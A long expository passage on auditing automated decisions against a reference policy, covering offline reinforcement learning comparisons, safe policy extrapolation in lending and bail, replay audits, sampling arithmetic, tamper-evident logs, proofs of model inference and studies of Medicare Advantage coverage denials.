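CQL was a large improvement in 2020 but is no longer one of the strongest methods. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, reimplemented a range of methods and compared them on nine datasets. No method did well on all nine, but ReBRAC and IQL were the strongest overall. The researchers then built a single program that combines components of earlier methods, and left CQL out because its performance didn't justify its complexity.

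In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) reached a similar result with simulated robots. The table shows the total score across the tasks of each kind, and higher is better.

| Method | Walking and running (15 tasks) | Robot hand (8 tasks) | Mazes (6 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the recorded behaviour | 744 | 94 | 120 |
| CQL | 1,010 | 94 | 304 |
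| IQL | 1,033 | 118 | 378 |
| CPQL (Kim and Oh's method) | 1,252 | 167 | 398 |

On the robot hand, CQL did no better than plain imitation. Kim and Oh attribute this to excessive pessimism. Their method moves the estimates closer to the value of the policy that produced the data. They also found that CQL's scores changed sharply with α.

This sensitivity is a bigger problem for an agency than for a robotics laboratory. Jackson and colleagues point out that researchers often choose such settings by trying many policies in the real environment, without reporting how many. An agency that did this would be testing values of α on real claimants.

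A bad choice may also look good in estimates made from the log. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) compared CQL with two other methods for managing the flow of work in a warehouse. CQL's estimated long-run value was 23% above the baseline's, more than twice the gain of either alternative. But its average immediate reward was 114% below the baseline's, and individual training runs ranged from 226% below to 17% above.

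### Extrapolating from a fixed rule

Other methods start from the baseline and depart from it only where the evidence is strong enough. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) presents one for baselines that always give the same answer to the same case. Such a baseline leaves no record of the opposite decision for the same kind of case, so the method needs an assumption about how outcomes vary between kinds of case. It then works out every outcome that fits both the data and the assumption, and picks the policy with the best worst-case outcome.

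Suppose a lender approves applicants with a credit score of at least 60. Applicants who score exactly 60 have a 10% default rate, and the lender breaks even when one in six borrowers defaults, as in the German loan data. If the lender assumes that the default rate changes by at most one percentage point per point of score, then at most 16% of applicants with a score of 54 would default, so it can safely approve them. At 53 the rate could be 17%, so the lender keeps refusing. If the rate might change by two percentage points per point of score, the cutoff falls only to 57. With no assumption, everyone below 60 might default, so the cutoff stays at 60. With limited data, the lender would replace the 10% with the top of its confidence interval.

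If the assumption is right, the new policy's average outcomes are at least as good as the baseline's, except for a chosen chance of error due to limited data. As in safe policy improvement, this guarantee doesn't prevent the new policy from denying people the baseline approved. For example, if 20% of borrowers who score 60 defaulted, the method would start refusing them.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a points system that advises judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, about people awaiting trial. The data came from an experiment with 1,891 first-arrest cases, in which the judge saw the system's scores in 948 cases chosen at random. Of all 1,891 cases, 109 led to a new violent crime. One part of the system flags defendants with 4 or more points as at raised risk of such a crime.

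The researchers counted each flag as a harm, because it may lead to detention. They limited how quickly the flag's effect could change from one point to the next, and worked at 80% confidence. If a violent crime is counted as between 1 and 11 times as harmful as a flag, the method raises the threshold from 4 to 6 points, which removes 95% of the flags. Above that range, the threshold stays at 4. When they let the method change the points themselves, every change it made also removed a flag.

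That leniency came partly from the penalty they assigned to a flag. When they instead assigned the penalty to the judge's decision to require cash bail, the method found no safe change, because the system had little effect on the judge's decisions.

Another part of the system combines two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of committing a new crime. It recommends cash bail if either score is 5 or 6, and otherwise recommends release on a signed promise to return. The researchers assumed that the effect of a recommendation is the sum of a part for each score. The data include cash bail recommendations for people with a middling score on one scale and a high score on the other, so the method could estimate the effect of recommending cash bail for people with middling scores on both. It could not estimate the effect of recommending release for anyone with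 a 5 or 6, because the data include no such recommendations. The paper notes that the data could therefore support only changes that made the system less lenient.

The estimates were also too noisy to support those changes, so the method mostly kept the existing recommendations. It recommended release for nearly everyone only in the extreme case where a violent crime was counted as no worse than a cash bail recommendation. Uncertainty kept it from recommending more cash bail, and a larger experiment might have removed that protection.

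### When officials knew more than the file shows

Extrapolation becomes harder if officials acted on information that isn't in the file, such as an applicant's answers in an interview. Approved and refused people with identical files may then differ, which is called hidden confounding. To handle it, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, assume that the hidden information multiplies or divides the odds of approval, given the file, by at most a number Λ (lambda). If Λ is 1, officials used nothing beyond the file.

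Suppose a lender's written rule refuses a certain kind of applicant, but loan officers approved 40% of them anyway, and 10% of those borrowers defaulted. With Λ at 2, between 5% and 20% of the refused applicants would have defaulted. If the lender approved every applicant of this kind, the overall default rate would be between 7% and 16%, which is below one in six, so approval is safe. With Λ at 3, the range is 6% to 22%, which extends above one in six, so the lender should keep its rule.

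For a baseline that treats nobody, Jin and colleagues prove that the policy with the best guaranteed improvement treats a person only if even the lowest possible effect is above zero. If the range of possible effects includes zero, the policy keeps the baseline decision. They also extend the objective to any baseline. By the same reasoning, where the baseline approves, the policy switches to denial only if even the highest possible effect of approval is below zero.

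Λ can't be determined from the data, so somebody has to judge how much officials knew. Like importance weighting, the method also needs every kind of file to have had a real chance of either decision. In simulations with 2,000 people, the method did best when the assumed Λ was somewhat below the true one, and it became too cautious with a much larger Λ.

As with the risky medical treatments discussed earlier, the choice of baseline determines whom this caution helps. The researchers used data on 9,223 applicants to a US job training programme, where motivated people may have been more likely both to attend and to earn more afterwards. A standard method that ignores this would train nearly everyone. The robust method became more selective as it allowed for a stronger effect of hidden motives, and it favoured people with more education but low earlier earnings. Its baseline was to train nobody,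 so applicants were denied training when the benefit was too uncertain.

### Limiting the risk across groups

A Bayesian version replaces the worst case with probabilities. Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2024), in *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, start with a prior, a statement of which effects are plausible before seeing the data, and update it with the data. Where the baseline policy left no examples of a decision, the method relies on the prior. For each kind of case, it calculates the probability that the new policy does worse than the baseline. It then averages these probabilities over all cases and looks for the policy with the best expected outcome that keeps the average below a limit.

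Their data come from the Vietnam War. The US military rated the security of each region from 1 to 5 by combining 20 scores through fixed tables, and regions with low ratings were more likely to be bombed. Dell and Querubin had earlier found that the bombing was largely counterproductive. Jia and colleagues used outcomes for 1,954 regions, measured in January 1970, to revise the tables. The revised system gave less weight to military factors and rated most regions as more secure, so the original had been too pessimistic and the revision was more lenient towards the people living there.

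However, the limit applies to the average across cases, so a 5% limit would allow a policy that is certain to harm one case in 20 as long as it harms no others.

The agency can make all three methods one-sided by accepting only their changes from denial to approval. The system then needs evidence that leniency is safe before it changes a denial, and the log may never provide that evidence.

### Approving some people at random

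The direct way to get that evidence is to approve a random sample of the people the system would refuse and observe their outcomes. Such trials fit a never-stricter bound because they only add approvals. Refusing a random sample of the people the reference approves would violate the bound.

Suppose a default costs the lender 5 units and a repaid loan earns it 1, so lending to a group is profitable if fewer than one in six borrowers default. The lender makes 300 trial loans to applicants of a kind it has always refused. If 30 of them default, the true default rate is probably between 7% and 14%, so the lender can start approving this group, and the trial itself makes a profit of 120 units. If 90 default, the trial loses 240 units, and the lender learns that it was right to refuse this group.

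If the lender randomly approves 5% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, each of those loans has a weight of 20 in later estimates, so a few unusual borrowers can distort the results, particularly in small groups.

Trial approvals can also hurt people, including borrowers who default. A public agency may have no legal power to pay someone who is ineligible under its rules. Random release on bail is much harder to defend than a random loan because it may harm a victim who never agreed to take part. Two people with identical files also get different answers, and the one who is refused may reasonably object.

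An agency can reduce these risks by starting with files close to the cutoff, capping the amounts, and promising not to reclaim money from people it paid as part of a trial. Each precaution makes the results less informative. The agency learns little about people far below the cutoff by testing people near it, and someone who repays a loan of 500 may not repay one of 20,000.

If the agency later adopts this year's system as its reference, including the random trial approvals, every future system must approve those files at least 5% of the time. The agency should therefore mark trial approvals in the log and leave them out when it defines the next reference.

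## How is compliance checked when the reference can be rerun on the records?

If the reference policy is software, an auditor can run it on the stored records of everyone the new system refused and count the violations, which are the cases the reference policy would have approved. If the records are complete and accurate, this shows whether the system obeyed the constraint in the past. An auditor who checks only a sample of the records can only estimate an upper limit on how common violations are.

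### Replay

Running the reference on logged inputs is replay. When both policies give fixed answers, it takes four steps:

1. Freeze the reference by keeping an exact copy that nobody may edit.
2. Take every denial from the log.
3. Run the frozen reference on the inputs stored with each denial.
4. Count the approvals.

In the 1,000-request example, the log contains 170 denials. The reference also denies 150 of them and approves the other 20. The auditor gets a list of those 20 households as well as a count, so the agency can go back and pay them.

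Replay needs no outcomes, so selective labels are no obstacle. The auditor can compare the two decisions on the day of the refusal.

When decisions are yes or no, the auditor only has to rerun the reference on denials, because an approval can't be stricter than the reference. With graded decisions, the auditor also has to rerun it on every award below the maximum.

Besides being frozen, the program has to take as inputs the date of the decision and anything it looks up elsewhere, such as a table of local rents. Suppose the rules approve single applicants only from the age of 25, and the program calculates ages from the current date. If an applicant was denied in March and turned 25 in June, an auditor who reruns the case in December would get an approval and record a violation that never happened.

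For ordinary software, replay takes little enough computation to be done on a huge scale. Amazon Web Services (2024) replaced the program that allows or refuses requests to its cloud services, which handles a billion requests a second, and checked the new one against quadrillions of real decisions. This testing took months, according to Rungta (2024) in *Trillions of Formally Verified Authorizations a day!*. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* explains that the engineers had also proved that the new code matched a written specification. They still compared it with the old program's real decisions, which can reveal mistakes in the specification itself that such a proof can't detect.

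### What the log must contain

| Field | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood at the time, including any that only the reference uses | The auditor can't run the reference, so the check fails completely |
| The decision, with any amount and duration | The auditor can't pick out the denials and reduced awards |
| Version of the reference in force that day | The auditor may apply the wrong year's income limit |
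| Version of the new system | The auditor can count violations but can't trace them to an update |
| Probability of approval and the random number, if the system randomises | The auditor can only compare approval rates over groups of cases |
| Later changes, such as appeals and cancelled approvals | An approval that the agency withdrew a week later looks like compliance |

The inputs to a past decision are easy to lose because many databases keep only the latest value. Suppose the reference approves households with an income below 1,800, and the new system denies one with 1,750. A month later the household's income rises to 1,900 and a clerk updates the file. When an auditor reruns the reference on the updated file, it also denies the household, so the auditor misses the violation.

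An agency can also lose inputs by no longer asking for them. If the new model doesn't use the number of children, somebody may drop that question from the form. The reference has a higher limit for families, so without that answer it can't be applied to cases between the two limits.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, but a benefits agency could probably comply without storing the data needed for a replay. The requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include deciding who gets public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, and even there it requires the input data only for searches that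 produced a match.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs with inputs, outputs and model versions leave out too much, because many failures come from how people delegate to a system, supervise it and repair its mistakes. If a caseworker can turn an approval into a denial, the log should therefore also record who changed the decision and what new facts, if any, that person had.

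Large language models are harder to rerun than written rules. Computers round after each addition, and the order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the machine is processing together. So the same model can give slightly different numbers for the same file, which can change the decision if the file is right at the threshold. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the minimum a log needs for an exact rerun, including the model version, the exact prompt, the software and hardware, and the other requests in the same batch. Even with all of this logged, a rerun can still differ, according to the paper.

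Cankaya (2026) is more optimistic in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. Repeated runs under identical conditions agreed to the last bit, except for a few compressed models whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the results of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. Recording the batch size adds only one whole number to the log per computation step.

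An agency whose reference is a language model can avoid most of this trouble by choosing one fixed installation as the official reference and running every replay on it.

### How many denials to check

With written rules, the auditor can replay all 170 denials in seconds and has no reason to sample. Sampling makes sense when each check is slow, such as when someone has to compare the logged inputs with the original payslips.

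The auditor should then draw the sample from the denials. A random 60 of the 170 contain seven violations on average, and the chance that they contain none is

(110/170) × (109/169) × … × (91/151) ≈ 0.0001.

There is one factor for each of the 20 violations, giving the chance that it falls among the 110 denials outside the sample if all the previous ones did. A sample of 60 from all 1,000 requests contains only 1.2 violations on average, and the chance of missing every one is

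(940/1,000) × (939/999) × … × (921/981) ≈ 0.29.

About 50 of those 60 checks go to approvals, which can't be violations.

The auditor needs a larger sample to find rarer violations. If a share p of a large number of denials are violations, a sample of k denials contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a 95% chance of finding one, the auditor needs 29 denials if p is 10%, 299 if it is 1% and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%. As Cankaya points out for a similar audit, the total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so an agency with a million denials a year needs about the same sample size as one with 100,000.

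If the auditor checks n denials and finds no violations, the true violation rate is probably below 3/n. A rate of p would produce a clean sample with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. This "rule of three" dates from a 1983 paper by Hanley, and *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) confirms that it approximates the exact one-sided 95% limit. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude from a run of successful operations that a technique is safe.

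If 60 denials are checked and none is a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate is 5%. That would be about eight of the 170 denials, but the true limit is six because the sample covers more than a third of them. *Missing data as data* makes the same point about crime reports, where finding no burglaries is stronger evidence when nearly the whole population has answered.

A sample can therefore put an upper limit on the violation rate, but it can't show that the system was never stricter. A single violation would disprove that, and after 169 clean denials, the one left unchecked could still be a violation. A full replay checks only the logged cases. If it finds no violations in 1,000 requests, the rate among similar future requests could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 violations a year for an agency that handles a million requests annually. The per-case bound also covers households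 that have never applied, so guaranteeing it requires a guard or a solver-based proof.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises against accepting a count of zero without asking how thoroughly researchers looked. In a replay, the equivalent question is how many records the reference failed to run on. If 10 of the 170 denials have missing inputs and the other 160 show no violations, the auditor should report a range of 0 to 10 violations.

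### When decisions are random

If either policy randomises, a single denial doesn't prove a breach, because a system with exactly the reference's probabilities still denies some files that a fresh draw from the reference would approve. If the log stores the new system's approval probability for each file, the auditor can rerun the reference to get its probability and compare the two. Approved files need checking too, because giving a file a 0.6 chance of approval when the reference gives it 0.7 is a breach even if the file was then approved. If both policies use the same stored random number, the auditor can also identify the applicants who were harmed, since the system denied them although the number was below the reference's approval probability.

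Without stored probabilities, the auditor has to compare approval rates within groups of similar files. Suppose the log contains 400 requests from lodgers, and replay shows that the reference would approve each with probability 0.7. It would approve 280 on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 9. The new system approved 252. A system with the reference's probabilities would have less than a 0.2% chance of approving so few, so the new one is almost certainly stricter with lodgers.

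With 100 lodgers and the same rates, the system would have approved 63, while the reference would approve 70 on average. A complying system would approve 63 or fewer about 8% of the time, so the evidence of a violation would be weak. Checking small groups requires records from a longer period.

The auditor should define the groups before looking at the decisions. If a system treats 20 groups exactly as the reference does, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will still flag one of them on average. Dividing the 5% by 20 keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, and the result for the 400 lodgers would still pass that stricter test. But the test checks the bound only on average within each group, so leniency towards some lodgers can hide harshness towards others.

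### Checking continuously

An agency will want to repeat these tests as new decisions arrive, but repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If it tests each month's decisions separately with a 5% false-alarm rate, a system that exactly matches the reference has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Testing the accumulated data after every decision also raises the false-alarm rate. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which is about monitoring automated risk decisions, explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance.

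Replaying every record avoids the problem when the policies give fixed answers, because a single violation proves non-compliance. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) treats this as the trivial case, in which the monitor can raise the alarm as soon as something happens that the permitted behaviour rules out. Random decisions need a more careful method, as do samples used to check that violations stay below a tolerated rate.

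One method is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at the same time with a chosen probability, so the auditor can look after every case and stop at any point. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version. After n observations, the interval extends on each side of the observed rate by

√(ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²).

δ is the total risk of error, say 5%, and the formula splits it over all possible values of n, with less for each later look. Suppose an auditor checks a random sample of denials as they come in and 12% are violations. After 100 checks the margin is 26 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. After 1,000 it is 9.5 points, so the true rate is at least 2.5%, and a regulator that tolerates 2% can act. If the auditor looked only once, after 1,000 checks, the same type of interval would have a margin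 of 4.3 points.

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives much narrower intervals. The method also covers sampling without replacement from a fixed set of records, such as one year's denials.

The same idea of betting leads to a test that is easy to run by hand. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, use it to check whether a system treats two groups equally. To test for strictness instead, the auditor can compare the system with the reference. The auditor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and, before seeing each decision, stakes a fraction λ of it on the system being too strict. The decision then multiplies the money by

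1 + λ × (r(x) − d),

where r(x) is the reference's probability of approval and d is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial. If the system approves at least as often as the reference, the auditor can't expect to gain. The chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1/20, however long the game lasts, so reaching 20 is an alarm with a 5% lifetime risk of being false.

Suppose r(x) is 0.7 for every file and the auditor always stakes half. Each approval multiplies the money by 0.85 and each denial by 1.35. If the system approves 70% of files, the average multiplier is exactly 1. If it approves only half, the money grows and reaches 20.6 after 22 approvals and 22 denials, which sets off the alarm. Halving the gap between the system's approval rate and the reference's roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed to detect it.

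The auditor can see each file before betting and can stake nothing on groups that seem well treated, so that leniency towards them doesn't reduce the winnings from a group that the system treats harshly. If the regulator tolerates a shortfall of two percentage points, the auditor subtracts 0.02 inside the bracket.

With a fixed stake, the money tends to shrink while the system complies, so a system that becomes strict only in its third year would take longer to catch. Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake after each result. In their tests on credit, census and health insurance data, the betting method stayed within its false-alarm limit and nearly always raised a justified alarm sooner than repeated conventional tests with the same false-alarm rate. It also worked when they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps.

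Some monitors offer a weaker guarantee. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor for loan-risk models that runs for at least 20 months on average before a false alarm when set to 5%. An agency that uses such a monitor for ten years can expect a few false alarms and needs staff to investigate them.

If the auditor sampled disabled applicants more heavily, or the system's own probabilities changed as it learned, importance weighting corrects for the uneven data. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) provides versions of this correction that stay valid at every point in time.

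### Logs the operator could alter

All these checks rely on the log, which usually belongs to the organisation under audit. An agency that wanted to hide the 20 violations could delete the records, raise the logged incomes above the limit, or claim that a stricter reference had been in force.

The agency can rule out the last of these by publishing a hash of the reference program, a short string computed from its code, before the first decision. Nobody can feasibly find a different program with the same hash, so the auditor can later confirm that the agency has handed over the original. The hash doesn't reveal the rules. If the system randomises, the agency should also publish a hash of a secret starting value beforehand, then combine that value with a public random number drawn later. Otherwise staff could redraw until they got the denial they wanted.

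Hashes can also protect the records. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a design for the actions of AI agents in which each record contains the time, the request, the exact rule versions, the result and the outcome of each condition. The system hashes each record together with the previous record's hash, so editing one income figure would change every later hash in the chain. Sensitive values can appear as hashes too, so the agency discloses them only when an auditor needs them.

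A hash chain alone doesn't prove that a log is complete or unaltered. *PerceptFence* (2026), which uses one in a screen-sharing assistant, reports that the check detects edits and reordering but accepts an empty log or one with its end cut off. An operator with the only copy could also edit a record and recompute all the later hashes.

Someone other than the operator therefore has to hold part of the evidence. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that AWS's own integrity check for its cloud logs requires trust in AWS, so a customer in a dispute with AWS can't rely on it. A claimant who challenges a benefits agency is in the same position. In *Mandato*, an outside service timestamps a hash of each batch of records, so an auditor can verify the log without trusting the operator. The public logs that record website security certificates work on similar principles, and they can prove that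 nobody has shown different versions of the log to different people. Such proofs are small. *Right to History* (2026) cites research in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only 3 kilobytes.

These checks don't catch an agency that enters a false income at the start or never logs the application. One remedy is to number each application on arrival and send the applicant a receipt with the stored inputs and their hash. A gap in the numbering then reveals a missing record, and applicants can spot a wrong income on their receipts. An auditor can also contact a random sample of refused applicants, using the sampling arithmetic above to choose the sample size.

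### Proof that the stated model made the decision

An operator could also log one model and run another. This matters less for fixed-answer policies, because replay needs only the inputs and the decision the applicant received, whichever model produced it. It does matter when the auditor relies on the model's logged probabilities or when a regulator has approved a particular version.

The check that takes the least computing power is to rerun the stated model on a random sample of the records. For a language model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, Cankaya estimates that rerunning 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each would take about three server processors a day, or at least 30 after allowing for the extra work of imitating the original chips exactly. A sample of that size would detect a false entry with 96% probability if 0.1% of the records were false. The auditor needs a copy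 of the model, which a company may refuse to provide.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids that. The operator commits to the model and attaches to each decision a short mathematical proof that this model produced it from the committed inputs. Anyone can check the proof in seconds or less without seeing the model or the file. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, review what it costs to produce one:

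| System | Model | Cost of producing the proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | About 13 minutes for a 2,048-token input |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds for one short input |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | One minute for up to 174 tokens |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | One second for 53 tokens |

These figures come from different machines and settings, so they allow only a rough comparison. *zkComposer* (2026) found that zkGPT needed 147.7 seconds to prove a 64-token response that took 0.095 seconds to generate, about 1,600 times as long. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined sold such proofs, and judged the proofs far too slow for the largest models. Attestable is about 20 times as fast per token as zkLLM, on a model more than twice the size, which suggests that proving is quickly getting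 faster.

Xia and colleagues also describe alternatives that require less computation. Secure hardware can certify which program it ran, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Several independent operators can also run the same computation and compare results, which works if at least one operator is honest.

The housing agency's reference is a handful of comparisons of income and household size, so proving what it does with a file should take much less computation than proving what a language model does. For each denial, the agency could publish a proof that the committed reference also denies the committed file. Anyone could then check every logged denial for violations without seeing any household's income.

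## How is compliance checked when the reference is human judgement?

An auditor can't rerun a doctor's or a caseworker's judgement on old records like a program, but can draw a random sample of denials and have qualified people decide those files again. This estimates the violation rate, though the estimate also reflects ordinary disagreement among the reviewers. Successful appeals are easier to count, but they come only from people who chose to appeal, so they can't replace a random sample.

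Researchers have used both kinds of evidence to study Medicare Advantage, whose plans are not allowed to use stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare. Applying those criteria often requires a doctor to judge what a patient needs.

### A random sample of denials

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), examined denials from 2019, when the limit still appeared only in CMS's manual. Investigators asked 15 of the largest insurers, which covered nearly 80% of Medicare Advantage members, to list every denial they issued from June 1 to June 7. The investigators drew a sample from the 282,830 denials listed, made up of 250 denials of prior authorization and 250 payment denials, in which an insurer refuses to pay for care the patient has already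 had.

The investigators grouped insurers by number of denials and drew a random sample from each group, a method called stratified sampling. To limit the paperwork, they took relatively few files from the insurers with the most denials and gave each of those files more weight. A prior authorization file from the top two insurers represented about 104 denials, compared with about 21 for one from the nine smallest.

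The investigators then excluded 70 files, all but three of them payment denials. Some were duplicate bills, or bills that a provider had sent only for the record. Others concerned extras such as gym memberships, which traditional Medicare doesn't cover, so there was no reference decision to compare the denial with. That left 247 prior authorization denials and 183 payment denials.

Specialists in Medicare coding and billing read all 430 files. In 268 of them the only questions were administrative, such as whether a claim had arrived on time. The other 162 also went to a physician in a suitable specialty. If the physician judged the care unnecessary, the denial stood. If the physician judged it necessary or wanted a second opinion, three physicians discussed the case and had to agree that the patient needed the care. A coding specialist then checked the request against Medicare's rules.

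| | Prior authorization denials | Payment denials |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible denials in the week | 12,273 | 160,378 |
| Share that met Medicare's coverage rules | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 8.9% to 19.3% | 11.7% to 26.8% |
| Share that met the rules and that the insurer reversed within three months | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.4% to 5.7% | 3.0% to 12.9% |

For payment denials, the claim also had to meet the insurer's own billing rules. The investigators concluded that traditional Medicare would probably have approved the 13%, which makes those denials violations. At the same weekly rate, these insurers would have issued about 85,000 such denials in 2019. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 5% of prior authorization requests in 2018, so violations probably came to less than 1% of all requests.

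Many of the prior authorization violations came from criteria that Medicare doesn't have. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. In other cases, insurers demanded documents they already had or didn't need. Most of the wrong payment denials came from staff mistakes, such as overlooking a document, and from badly programmed software. One programming error may have affected 163 other payment requests. The sample contained too few violations to estimate how common each cause was.

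In some cases, the reference policy itself was unclear. In one, an insurer had refused a CT scan because the patient had not had an x-ray first, although Medicare's policy says that no general rule requires other tests before a CT scan. The physicians agreed that the patient needed the scan. But CMS officials told the investigators that insurers could add evidence-based criteria that didn't "contradict" Medicare's, and HHS OIG could not determine whether CMS would object to the x-ray requirement. That question was about what the rule meant, so better reviewers would not have settled it. CMS accepted all three of the study's recommendations, including clearer guidance on such criteria, and later adopted the closed list of permitted criteria described earlier.

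### Appeals are a selected sample

Two further studies from June 2026 look at how often insurers denied requests for care after a hospital stay and how often they reversed those denials. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examines skilled nursing facilities. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* examines long-term care hospitals, which treat patients with several serious conditions, and inpatient rehabilitation, for example after a stroke. Both use June 2024 data for 19 insurers. These insurers cover 29.3 million people, about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), a medical association for long-term care.

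The next table converts the percentages from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) into numbers per 1,000 requests.

| Per 1,000 requests | Skilled nursing | Rehabilitation | Long-term hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer denied | 120 | 540 | 650 |
| Patient or provider appealed | 22 | 167 | 234 |
| Insurer reversed the denial | 21 | 72 | 84 |
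| Reversals as a share of appeals | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| Reversals as a share of all denials | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| Nobody appealed | 98 | 373 | 416 |

Only 18% of nursing facility denials led to an appeal, and 95% of those appeals succeeded, so about 17% of all nursing facility denials were reversed (0.18 × 0.95). That is not far above the 13% for the other two kinds of care, though the gap in reversal rates on appeal is much larger. Per 1,000 requests, long-term hospitals had four times as many reversals as nursing facilities. Even when an appeal succeeded, the denial had delayed care by five to six days on average.

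At least 17% of nursing-facility denials therefore ended in a reversal. How many of the remaining denials were wrong is unknown, because people who appeal differ from people who don't. They may have stronger cases, or a hospital with staff who know how to appeal. Take 1,000 nursing-facility denials, of which patients appeal 180 and win 171, and assume for the moment that insurers decide every appeal correctly. Two very different situations produce exactly these figures:

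| | Most wrongly refused patients appeal | Few wrongly refused patients appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 190 | 855 |
| Appeals against them, all successful | 171 (90%) | 171 (20%) |
| Correct denials | 810 | 145 |
| Appeals against them, all unsuccessful | 9 (1%) | 9 (6%) |

Wrong denials make up 19% of the total in one situation and 86% in the other. This is the selective labels problem again, except that here the patient's decision to appeal determines which answers the auditor sees.

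The 2022 study avoided the problem by sampling from all denials. Insurers had reversed only about a fifth of the prior authorization violations within three months (2.8% out of 13.3%), although they had reversed every violation in the sample that someone appealed. These figures suggest that a count of reversals can miss most violations, since most can go uncorrected even when appeals usually succeed.

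A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, argues in *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings* (Becker's) that providers often add information that was missing from the original request. If so, the two decisions were based on different facts, and the first denial may have been no stricter than the reference. KFF suggests that insurers may also reverse denials to protect their star ratings, because a denial the insurer upholds goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's ratings. An insurer that expects few appeals may do better by reversing every denial that is appealed.

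An unsuccessful appeal doesn't prove that the denial was right, because the insurer is judging its own decision. Reversal rates for rehabilitation ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. The insurer with the 14% rate may make careful first decisions, or it may reject good appeals.

### Differences between insurers

Denial rates also varied widely, as Becker's' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports:

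| Insurer | Long-term hospital requests denied | Rehabilitation requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| CVS Health (Aetna) | 80% | 51% |
| Humana | 72% | 54% |
| UnitedHealth | 71% | 66% |
| The other 16 insurers together | 42% | 41% |

Insurers' denial rates for nursing facilities ranged from 0.4% to 23%. Insurers with the same coverage rules and similar patients shouldn't differ this much, but some may have different patients or receive more doubtful requests from hospitals. Snowbeck (2026), in *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*, quotes the inspector general's view that higher rates at for-profit insurers suggest a financial motive. That fits the incentive created by fixed payments, though comparing rates can't identify which patients were wrongly refused.

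In the nursing-facility study, naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, handled half of all requests on behalf of several insurers. It denied 14% of them, while insurers that decided for themselves denied 11% and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal, close to the 95% rate for all denials. A 2023 class action accuses the company of using faulty artificial intelligence to deny care. UnitedHealth replies that only medical directors make coverage decisions.

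AHIP objects that many denials have administrative causes, such as a provider outside the plan's network. It also cites an earlier estimate by the inspector general that traditional Medicare paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion in 2013 for care that was not reasonable and necessary. If that estimate is right, an insurer can follow Medicare's written criteria and still refuse some requests that traditional Medicare would have paid for. Both objections are good reasons to read the files before calling a denial a violation, but they don't explain why the insurers themselves reversed nearly every nursing-facility denial that someone challenged.

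### When reviewers disagree

Reading the files also introduces errors, because two qualified doctors can reach different conclusions about the same patient. HHS OIG lists its reviewers' clinical judgement among the study's limitations but gives no rate of disagreement, so the numbers below are invented.

Suppose an auditor reviews 1,000 denials. A large panel of doctors would call 50 of them violations and 950 correct. Any one reviewer recognises 80% of the violations but would also have approved 8% of the requests that the insurer correctly denied. That reviewer reports 116 violations, of which 40 are real and 76 are false, so the total is more than twice the true number. If the insurer had committed no violations, the reviewer would still report 80.

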